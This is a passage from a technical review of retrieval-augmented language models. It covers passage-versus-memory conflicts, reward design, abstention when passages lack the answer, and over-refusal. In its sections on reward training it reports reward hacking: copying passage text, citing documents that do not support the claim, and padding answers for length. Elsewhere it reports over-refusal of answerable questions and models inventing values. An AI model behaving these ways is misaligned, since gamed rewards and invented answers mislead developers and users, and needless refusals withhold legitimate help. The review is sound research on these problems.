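Context-DPO, CANOE and Knowledgeable-R1 all report results on ConFiQA, but they count different answers as correct. For the Bobby Moore question, Context-DPO and CANOE reward "Željko Komšić", while Knowledgeable-R1 rewards "Charles III". On false passages, a model with a perfect score under one rule would score zero under the other.

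Their measurements are compatible, although their descriptions of the problem also sound contradictory. Bi and colleagues, and Si and colleagues, warn that models rely too much on memory, while the paper on Knowledgeable-R1 warns that passages override it. Si and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5 7B gave the passage's answer to 61.0% of ConFiQA's questions. In the Knowledgeable-R1 experiments, the same model gave the true answer in only 8% to 13% of cases when the passages were false. The model mostly followed the passage in both studies, and the two groups disagree about whether that is too often or not often enough.

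Like FaithEval and ClashEval, these methods differ in policy. Context-DPO and CANOE reward faithfulness to the passages, while Knowledgeable-R1 rewards correctness. CARE and CTRL-RAG don't clearly belong to either group, since they reward correct answers and were trained on ordinary datasets.

| Method | What earns the reward | Right answer if a training passage is false |
|---|---|---|
| Context-DPO | The response that follows the passage | The passage's |
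| CANOE | The passage's answer, and a long answer that conveys it | The passage's |
| CARE | The correct answer and quotations from the passage | Not part of the design |
| CTRL-RAG, combined | A correct answer that depends on a supporting passage | Not part of the design |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | The true answer | The true one |

Even under the same policy, scores from different papers are hard to compare. On ConFiQA's single-step questions, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 12.1% of the time according to Bi and colleagues and 52.2% according to Si and colleagues. Bi and colleagues don't count replies that also mention the real answer, which probably explains part of the gap.

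### Rewards that models earn without using the passage well

Copying is the simplest way to earn a reward for matching the passage. When Si and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with ordinary GRPO on their short questions, without the reward for long answers, it began to copy pieces of the passage even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o's rating of its long answers fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5, whereas the full method raised it to 79.7. The researchers discarded the faithfulness scores for these answers because copied text agrees with the passage even when it doesn't answer the question. The reward for long answers prevents this copying, but it can miss invented facts, because an answer that contains the right fact along with several invented ones can still lead the model to the right short answer.

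Citations can be just as empty. Tan and colleagues describe a common reward that counts how many of the supporting documents an answer cites:

citation reward = supporting documents cited / all supporting documents

The program checks only for a marker such as "[doc 2]", so a model can earn full marks by listing the right numbers next to claims that the documents don't support. CARE's quotation score has a similar weakness, because it checks that the quoted words occur in the passage but not that they are relevant to the question. Wang and colleagues themselves call it a loose constraint.

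The likelihood reward in CTRL-RAG is harder to satisfy with a bare marker, but it is summed over tokens, so longer answers can earn a higher reward. Without a correction for length, the model soon wrote repetitive answers that ran to the maximum length. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens stopped answers from growing at all and slowed learning, so Tan and colleagues divided by the square root of that number instead. Document numbers also earned a high reward. Tan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model relies on its evidence, but a document number is hard to guess without the document, whether or not the claim beside it is sound.

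A reward for output format can also change how a model uses its search results. With a format reward, Search-R1 became slightly more accurate, but the share of its reasoning that used the results fell by more than half, which a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed. Zhou and colleagues read some of its output and found that it often went straight from one set of results to the next query until it ran out of searches, then had to answer with nothing in its reasoning to support the answer.

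Using a model as the grader avoids some of these tricks but adds the grader's own errors. Zhou and colleagues list known biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position or being too confident in a verdict, and a later section covers how reliable such graders are. Their results also show that the choice of grader can matter a lot. On HotpotQA, the text search found Search-R1's final answer in its reasoning 77.4% of the time, but a model trained to judge whether one text implies another accepted only 46.1%. They read the cases and found that this model often rejected short answers that did follow from the reasoning, so using it as a reward would have penalized Search-R1 for many good answers.

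## Teaching a model to decline when the passages lack the answer

Rewarding a model for using the passages helps only if they contain the answer. Searches often fail to find it, and a model trained to answer from the text may then take an answer from passages that don't answer the question. The model should decline in that case if it is allowed to use only the passages, but if it may also use its memory, it should decline when its memory is too weak to trust.

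Search results can fall short of the question "Who is the president of Peru?" in different ways:

- No passage is relevant. The search returns only a page on Peruvian geography.
- The passages are relevant but incomplete. One describes the presidential palace and another reports that a new president took office in July, but neither gives a name.
- The passages answer only part of the question. Suppose the user also asks when the president took office and how long the term lasts. The report of Fujimori's inauguration gives the name and the date but not the length of the term, so a good reply answers two parts and declines the third.

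Models cope best with something like the geography page. They decline less often when the text looks closer to an answer.

### Defining sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of sufficient context that works without an answer key. A question has sufficient context if and only if it has a plausible answer given the information in all the passages supplied with it. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient.

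Context can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. The 2018 page that names Martín Vizcarra is sufficient context for the question about Peru's president, although its answer is out of date. A system can therefore apply the definition to live questions, for which nobody has the right answer yet, but it doesn't protect against false passages.

A model may combine facts from several passages, but it may not invent the link between them. A context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It is sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to name Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if another sentence says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

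To label large datasets, Joren and colleagues use an automatic rater, a language model that reads the question and context and returns "sufficient" or "insufficient". They tested several raters on 115 human-labelled cases, many of them deliberately hard. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 93.0% correctly when given instructions and one worked example, and 87.0% without the example. Checking whether the correct answer appears in the text, which requires an answer key, was 80.9% accurate.

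A cheaper rater, FLAMe, was right on 87.8% of examples. It accepts only short inputs, so the researchers split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and labeled the whole context sufficient if any chunk was. This method can wrongly label a context insufficient when the answer requires facts from two chunks.

### Early tests of unanswerable questions

The best-known early test is SQuAD 2.0, introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). Paid workers wrote 53,775 questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph seems to answer but doesn't. Each question had to fit the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain something of the type the question asked for. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but doesn't name. The paragraph also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which a model might wrongly give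 as the answer.

The best system scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always declines. It estimated the probability that a question had no answer and declined when that probability exceeded a threshold tuned on separate data. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the tempting phrase that the question's writer had in mind. Scores were at least 15.4 points higher when a program generated the unanswerable questions. The researchers also checked 100 supposedly unanswerable questions written by people and found that 7 did have an answer.

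Larger models did better on the same questions. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, found that GPT-4o declined 83.5% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and only 5.1% of the answerable ones. When they replaced each answerable question's paragraph with one from an unrelated question, GPT-4o declined 100% of the questions and GPT-3.5 declined 99.2%. With no paragraph, both declined only about 40%. Even an irrelevant paragraph seems to cue a model to answer from the text, whereas with no paragraph it can answer from memory.

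Models can fail to decline when the question is yes-or-no. On BioASQ's biomedical questions, all yes-or-no, none of the six models ever declined when given an irrelevant passage, and they tended to answer "no".

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023) applied the test to retrieval systems with a benchmark called RGB. It measures "negative rejection", or declining when none of the retrieved documents contains the answer, and the six models tested struggled with this. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) used RGB to compare five ways of prompting the model and organizing the documents. With the best of these, GPT-4o-mini rejected 42.66% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-3.5 rejected 33%. Both models are old, so these rates don't show how well current assistants would do.

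### Wrong answers from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues used their rater to separate search failures from model failures. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered well when the context was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Supplying passages also made the models decline less. Claude's share of declined questions fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suspect that any text makes a model more confident. Part of the drop is desirable because many of the passages did contain the answer, so the wrong answers given with insufficient context are a clearer sign of a problem.

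The same models also gave correct answers in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these to memory. In other cases the model guessed the answer to a yes-or-no question, or it found one needed fact in the passage and remembered the rest. For example, one question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses, and a model that remembers the series can supply the role. A system that declines whenever the context is insufficient would lose all these correct answers, which is acceptable under a passage-only policy but not under a passage-first one.

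More text can make declining harder even if none of it contains the answer. Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, asked four models 1,500 questions about lab results and medications that a patient's record never mentions. The models declined 88% to 99% of the questions when given only the patient's last visit, but 70% to 91% when given the full record. Some of the difference arose because the grading program missed wordy refusals, but more lenient grading still leaves an average gap of 9 points, down from 16. In about half of the real failures with the full record, the model made up a value.

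Search results also rarely indicate that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that they were unanswerable, such as a statement that the matter is uncertain. Models in that study answered most accurately with web search, but they were not best at abstaining with it. They abstained second best with a collection that returned poor results.

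### Reasoning models notice gaps but answer anyway

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that models that reason at length are less likely to notice missing information and decline. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Only some of the questions involve passages. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or concern events after the model's training. In several mathematics and science sets, the researchers had deleted the information needed to solve the problem.

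Two reasoning models were more accurate on answerable problems than the ordinary models they were built from, but they declined 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. Allowing one of the reasoning models more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy further, while its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Model size hardly mattered, since Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters declined about as well as the version with 8 billion. A system prompt describing when to decline helped both the reasoning and the ordinary models. Llama 3.1 8B judged which replies counted as declining, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

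The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) measured this mismatch. A judge model read the reasoning to see whether the tested model had noticed the missing information, then checked whether the tested model declined to answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed in 45.3% of cases but declined in only 18.6%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking noticed in 52.9% but declined in 21.1%. In more than half of the cases where these models noticed the gap, they filled it with an assumption and answered anyway.

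Better reading might help a model notice more often that the passages lack the answer, but the model also has to learn to decline when it notices.

### Misleading passages defeat abstention prompts

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, August 2026) tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question came with five passages. In the "missing" condition, all five were high-ranking search results that lacked the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one passage was edited to support a false answer, and the other four contained no answer.

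When instructed to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. They answered 41.6% on average when given a misleading passage, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name. The table compares this instruction with other methods.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with true passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
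| Instruction to abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Same, with reasoning about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if a confident answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts a confident answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The two methods in the last rows stop most of the false answers but also discard many good answers. Both methods fail when the model's memory is weak, and without passages these models correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading condition.

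Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, even a correct one. But a fluent passage that supports a false answer is sufficient context by the definition above, so a model that answers from it has followed the instruction, and under a passage-only policy the false name is the expected reply. The experiment does show that asking whether the passages are sufficient can't reveal whether they are true.

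### Questions that the passages answer in part

A single label for the whole context doesn't capture partial coverage. If a question has three parts and the context covers two, the context counts as insufficient. In a pilot study in November 2026, Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored each part separately. He wrote five three-part questions on subjects such as student admissions and British visas, and supplied reference material for one, two or all three parts. Two models answered each of the 30 combinations five times, with and without an added instruction to answer only from the material and point out any part it didn't cover.

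| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a claim about an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Added an unsupported claim to a covered part | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Withheld a covered part | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The instruction almost eliminated gap-filling, so the high rates without it reflect the models' default behavior rather than the limits of their ability. But the instruction also made the smaller model decline some questions whose answers were in the material.

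The remaining errors mostly made the material sound more certain than it was. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5", about an English test, became "the score needed is 6.5". These errors are easy to miss. When a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the same replies, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. Without the instruction, the original judge put Haiku ahead of Llama by 10 percentage points in overall accuracy, but the stronger judge found no clear difference.

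The exact rates mean little because there were only 30 cases, all written by one person. The method is still useful, because a single grade for the whole reply can't show that it answered two parts properly and invented the third.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether a model should risk an answer depends on how much harm a wrong one does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and declining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

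p − k × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when

p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, k is 3 and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 60%, answering would score 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.60 on average. For k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and for k = 9 it is 90%.

When k is 0, the threshold is also 0, and any guess is at least as good as declining. Most reinforcement learning for search agents creates this incentive. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers usually reward only correct answers, as in Search-R1, so a refusal earns no more than a wrong guess. This fits a result from Kirichenko and colleagues, who followed one model, Tülu 3, through its training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization mostly improved abstention, but the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with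 checkable answers, reduced it.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and usually lowers the error rate too. In a made-up example with 100 questions, the model has a 95% chance of being right on 40, 80% on 20, 60% on another 20 and 20% on the last 20.

| Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
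| None | 100% | 70 | 30 | 30% | 40 | −20 |
| 50% | 80% | 66 | 14 | 17.5% | 52 | 24 |
| 75% | 60% | 54 | 6 | 10% | 48 | 36 |
| 90% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 36 | 32 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% avoids eight wrong answers but loses twelve right ones. This is worthwhile when k is 3 but not when k is 1.

The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If only 60% of its answers are right when its confidence is 80%, the 20 questions in that group produce 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones. At k = 3, the group then scores −12 points instead of +4.

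Joren and colleagues estimated the chance that an answer is right from two signals, the rater's label and the model's own confidence. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asked the model whether they were correct. For commercial models, they asked once for the model's two most likely answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the signals into one score, and the system declines to answer when the score is below a chosen threshold. The answering model stays unchanged, so the operator can move the threshold without retraining.

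Combining the rater's label with confidence raised accuracy among the answered questions by up to 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with confidence alone. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by over 10% for Gemma 27B at its strictest settings and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time overall, and adding the rater's label did not improve its accuracy.

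### Training with examples of refusal

The simplest training method is to replace the answer with "I don't know" in some examples. Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral, but the tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, had more success with preference pairs. Their method, Trust-Align, follows a passage-only policy and treats a question as answerable if the documents support at least one of the claims in the reference answer. The researchers built about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents. For the unanswerable ones, they chose documents similar to the useful ones but without the answer, much like the hard distractors described earlier. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B then answered them all, and about 41,000 of its replies contained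 at least one of five errors:

- an inaccurate answer
- an answer where it should have refused
- a refusal where it should have answered
- redundant citations
- citations that don't support the claim

The researchers built 19,000 preference pairs, using the worst of these replies as the rejected responses. The preferred response was a cited answer that GPT-4 put together, or a refusal if the documents did not contain enough information to answer. They then trained models on the pairs with DPO.

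The Trust-Align paper measures refusals by averaging two F1 scores, one for the questions a model should answer and one for those it should refuse. Its test set from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, has 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable questions. A model that answers everything gets 78.3 on the first score and 0 on the second, for an average of 39.15. Llama 3 8B trained with Trust-Align scored 65.49. When all unanswerable questions were left out of its training data, the model answered every test question and scored 39.15.

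The examples of refusal seem to matter more than the method of training on them. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred replies gave Llama 3 8B a refusal score of 66.06, slightly above DPO's. DPO mainly improved the citations.

### Rewards for justified refusals

Reinforcement learning can pay for a refusal directly, provided that the developer knows which training questions lack the necessary information. Gu and colleagues use this reward for the outcome:

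| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has enough information | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lacks information | Not possible | 0 | +1 |

The penalty stops the model from refusing everything. But wrong answers cost nothing, so the reward teaches the model to recognize missing information, not to be careful with hard questions. Let s be the chance that the question has enough information, and c the chance of solving it if it does. Answering then earns s × c on average, and refusing earns (1 − s) − s. Answering is the better choice when

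s > 1 / (2 + c)

With c = 0.9, that means answering whenever s is above about 34%, even though the question is then more likely than not to be unanswerable. A developer who wants more caution would have to penalize wrong answers.

The full method, Judge-Then-Solve, is meant to make the model decline when it notices that a question is unanswerable. The model must first decide whether the question can be answered, and if it decides no, it must stop and decline. Further rewards require the reply to match this verdict and favour shorter replies when the model wrongly answers an incomplete question.

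| Method | R1-Distill: noticed | R1-Distill: declined | R1-Distill: right on complete questions | Qwen3: noticed | Qwen3: declined | Qwen3: right on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Outcome reward only | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
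| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After the full training, both models declined almost every time they detected a gap. Qwen3 detected only slightly more gaps than it did with the prompt alone, so most of its remaining failures are gaps it did not detect. The training lowered both models' scores on complete questions by 4 to 5 points. A prompt achieved much of the gain without training, so it is worth trying first.

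A user who gets a bare refusal doesn't learn what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse first and then name the missing information or ask for it. *GRACE* (2026) suits a passage-first policy because its model still gives its best answer when the evidence falls short, but labels it as coming from its own knowledge. The reward depends on choosing the right label.

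### Over-refusal

A model that declines every question would rank first on a test made up only of unanswerable ones. Such a test would miss over-refusal, which means declining a question that the model could have answered properly. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measures how often a model declines although its documents are sufficient. The rate was 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 21.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.0% for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking.

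Prompts can make a model refuse far too often. In experiments by Song and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered only 1.5% of the ASQA questions when the prompt included two worked examples, although 64% were answerable. Training with Trust-Align corrected most of this. The trained model answered 535 of the 948 questions (56.4%), but 610 were answerable, so it must have refused at least 75 that it should have answered. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, it answered 155 of 1,000 when 207 were answerable, so it refused at least 52 answerable questions.

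*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models given only irrelevant documents refuse questions they could have answered correctly from memory. Such refusals are a fault in a general assistant but are required in a system limited to its passages. The study also found that better refusals didn't necessarily come with more accurate confidence.

To detect over-refusal, a tester can first ask each question with a sufficient passage and a prompt that doesn't mention declining, and keep the questions that the model gets right. The over-refusal rate is the share of these that the model declines under the new prompt or after the new training. The result depends on which prompt is used to select the questions. Setiawan selected those that each model answered correctly under the abstention prompt itself, so that prompt's over-refusal rate with true passages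 had to be zero. In a direct comparison with the plain prompt, 378 answers turned into refusals. Of these, 45.8% had been correct, or about 173 of 3,000 replies. The other 54.2% had been wrong, so the model was right to drop them. A checking prompt described in the next section also makes models withhold answers that their passages support.

The tester should then give the model the same questions without the supporting passage and report both rates together. If a new prompt raises refusals equally with and without the passage, the model has become more reluctant to answer but no better at telling when the answer is missing. The stated reasons are also worth checking, because a model can decline an unanswerable question for a reason unrelated to what is missing. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) therefore separates refusals into those that identify the actual problem, those that are generic, and those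 that give a wrong reason.

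## Changing which source the model uses without retraining it

An operator can't always retrain a model, because it may run on another company's servers or several customers with different policies may share one copy. The operator can still change how much the model relies on retrieved passages by rewording the prompt, adjusting the probabilities used to pick each token, or altering signals inside the network. An operator can reword the prompt for any model, but adjusting the probabilities requires a service that returns them, and altering internal signals requires a copy of the weights.

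### A prompt that checks the passage

In November 2026, Lai and Huang reported that a prompt asking models to check a passage before using it made them more likely to repeat false claims. Their benchmark, FutureBench, has 3,629 questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of those five models and a sixth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

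Each model answered the same question with the same passage under several prompts, so only the instructions differed. The baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they disagreed, give the answer it believed. The "Verify" prompt instructed the model to check whether the passage was sufficient, relevant and consistent, and to decline to answer if it wasn't. It also instructed the model to base its answer mainly on the passage and use its own knowledge only to spot obvious contradictions and unsupported claims.

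The table shows the results for the older events.

| Model | False answer adopted, baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Right with true passage, baseline | Right with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
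| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

When asked whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra without a passage. Given a false passage naming Julian Castro, it still answered Becerra under the baseline prompt but switched to Castro under Verify. Like the abstention prompts tested on misleading passages, such a check doesn't show whether a passage is true.

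Most of the harm occurred on questions that the models could answer on their own, according to the no-context probe. GPT-5.1's rate of adopting false answers rose by 37.3 percentage points on the 1,422 questions it could answer on its own and by 13.9 points on the other 403. Of the 599 replies that switched to the false answer, 552 had been correct.

With true passages, the lost answers mostly became refusals (536 of 550 for GPT-5.1). On 186 questions, GPT-5.1 accepted the false passage but refused to answer with the true one. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and a program checked that each true passage contained the answer, which doesn't guarantee that the passage supports it. On the newer events, where the models could rarely fill such a gap from memory, GPT-5.1 lost only 8.9 points with Verify and o4-mini lost 2.5, though DeepSeek-V3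 and Llama 4 Maverick still lost more than 19.

With false passages about the newer events, however, only o4-mini adopted clearly more false answers under Verify, 94.2% compared with 80.5%. Claude's rate fell from 71.6% to 60.9%, but in 243 of the 247 cases where it stopped giving the false answer, it refused to answer instead. Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%.

### Separating the check from the priority

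The Verify prompt combines a check with a rule about which source takes priority. To separate them, Lai and Huang ran two more prompts on the 902 newest questions. "Passage-first" gives the passage priority without any check. "Soft" asks the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and to prefer its knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The table shows how often five models adopted the false answer.

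| Model | Soft | Baseline | Verify | Passage-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.5% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 97.0% |
| o4-mini | 69.0% | 82.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

The priority rule alone raised adoption in every model, and moving from Passage-first to Verify, which adds a check, lowered it again. For Llama 4 Maverick, the check lowered adoption by more than the priority rule had raised it, but for o4-mini it removed only 1.8 of the 15.1 points the rule had added.

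This supports blaming the priority rule, with two reservations. First, the check is not the only difference between the prompts. When the passage falls short, Passage-first lets the model fall back on memory, while Verify tells it to decline, so the drop from Passage-first to Verify may come from the option to decline. Second, the comparison covers only recent events, which the models could seldom answer from memory. Most of the harm from Verify occurred on older events, where nobody has tested the two instructions separately.

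Lai and Huang then tried a memory-first prompt, in which they warned the model that the passage may be deliberately misleading and told it to put its own knowledge first. On the older events, this prompt restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under Verify. For the other models, it restored 82.5% to 94.7%. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the baseline.

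Comparing the results with the baseline gives a better idea of what the prompt adds, since the baseline already had those answers right. On questions it could answer from memory, GPT-5.1 adopted 33.1% of the false answers under the baseline and 12.9% under the memory-first prompt. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rates were 74.1% and 53.5%, so even with an explicit warning it still repeated more than half of the false claims it could have corrected.

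The loss in performance with true passages may not stay small in a search assistant. Most FutureBench questions are about particular past events, for which a model either knows the answer or doesn't. The results are therefore weak evidence about facts that have changed, for which a memory-first policy can preserve an outdated answer.

### Three policies as instructions

Passage-only, passage-first and memory-first instructions can each call for a different reply to the same input. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested whether models change their replies to fit the instruction. They gave all three instructions to two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with passages that matched the model's memory, contradicted it or were irrelevant to the question. They counted a reply as correct if it followed the instruction, even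 when the answer was factually false.

A question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all nine combinations of instruction and passage. No model scored above 50%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored close to zero. This standard is strict, since a model that handled each combination correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 47%.

The separate results are more useful to an operator because they show that the same instruction, like the wording of a question, can raise accuracy in one model family and lower it in another. When a passage contradicted memory, the passage-only instruction raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by nearly 20 points compared with the two instructions that allow memory, but lowered Llama 3.1's by up to 10.2 points.

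The passage-only instruction also lowered accuracy on HotpotQA when the passages contained the answer and agreed with the model's memory, by up to 12.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B and up to 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and colleagues sampled questions that the models got wrong only under this instruction. The model had answered "I don't know" in 84% to 98% of Qwen's cases and 52% to 84% of Llama's. With irrelevant passages, where that is the correct answer, Llama's accuracy fell by up to 60.1 points as the number of passages grew, while Qwen's hardly changed, so an operator who sends 30 passages should test the instruction with that many.

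Failures to follow the memory-first instruction are harder to interpret, because a model can't answer from memory if it doesn't know the fact. The researchers screened the questions in their own synthetic set to make sure that every model knew the underlying facts, but they acknowledge that the two public datasets lack this control.

Context-faithful prompting, a method from 2023, tries to make a model rely more on the passage by presenting it as somebody's opinion and asking what that person thinks. The passage then no longer appears to contradict the model's memory, since a model can report an opinion without endorsing it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tested a version with added instructions on Llama 3 8B. On the single-step questions of ConFiQA, whose passages are false, the share of answers taken from the passage rose from 26.2% to 66.2%. On HotpotQA questions for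 which the passage was right and the model's memory wrong, answers from memory fell from 13.9% to 10.7%, but the model also became worse at reading the passage, and correct answers fell from 60.3% to 47.8%. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, a similar prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's exact matches on FaithEval from 53.1% to 15.1%, though some of that drop could come from a change in the form of the replies rather than from more wrong answers.

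### Context-aware decoding

A program that can read the model's probabilities can steer it towards the passage without relying on it to follow an instruction. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for every token, once with the passage and once without, and favours tokens that the passage made more likely.

The method starts from the ordinary probability p(y | x, z), where x is the question, z the passage and y the next token. The ratio p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) measures how much the passage raised that token's probability. Multiplying the ordinary probability by this ratio, raised to a power a, gives

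new p(y) ∝ p(y | x, z) × [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)]^a = p(y | x, z)^(1+a) / p(y | x)^a

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. Both runs also include the tokens already written. Setting a = 0 changes nothing, and a larger a strengthens the correction.

Suppose a model remembers Castillo as president and reads a short report that names Fujimori. Treat each name as one token. "Castillo" has a probability of 0.9 without the report and 0.6 with it, and "Fujimori" has 0.1 and 0.4. With a = 1:

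- Castillo: 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4
- Fujimori: 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6

Dividing by the total of 2.0 gives 0.2 for Castillo and 0.8 for Fujimori, so the answer in the report is now the more likely one. This calculation favors the passage's answer whether or not it is correct. If the model correctly remembered Fujimori and the passage were the 2018 page naming Martín Vizcarra, the same figures would raise the probability of "Vizcarra" to 0.8.

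The method had large effects on older base models. On Natural Questions passages with swapped names, LLaMA 30B gave the substituted name 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. Its accuracy on the original passages rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5 11B, which had already been instruction-tuned, gained only 4.1 points on the passages with swapped names and lost 3.0 points on the original ones.

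Newer instruction-tuned models may not benefit at all from context-aware decoding, which is meant to make models answer from the passage more often. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* found that it lowered the share of answers taken from the passage on ConFiQA's single-step questions, from 49.0% to 38.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 64.2% to 62.0% for Qwen3 8B.

One possible reason is that the program corrects every token, including those that have nothing to do with a conflict. Suppose that memory and passage agree on a word, so its probability is 0.95 in both runs, while a stray word rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 when the passage is present. With a = 1, the right word scores 0.95² / 0.95 = 0.95 and the stray word scores 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1. The program therefore prefers the stray word, even though the model gave it a probability of only 1% with the passage present.

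### Correcting only where the sources conflict

CK-PLUG leaves most tokens alone. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, presented it at the ICLR conference as a dial that an operator can turn towards the passage or towards memory. For each token, the program compares the model's uncertainty in the two runs. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y), summed over possible tokens y

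confidence gain = H without the passage − H with the passage

A passage that supports the model's memory usually makes it more certain, so the gain is positive. A negative gain suggests a conflict. In the Castillo example, the entropy is 0.47 bits without the report and 0.97 with it, so the gain is −0.50 and the program steps in. It then scores each token as

score(y) = α × log p(y | x) + (1 − α) × log [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)]

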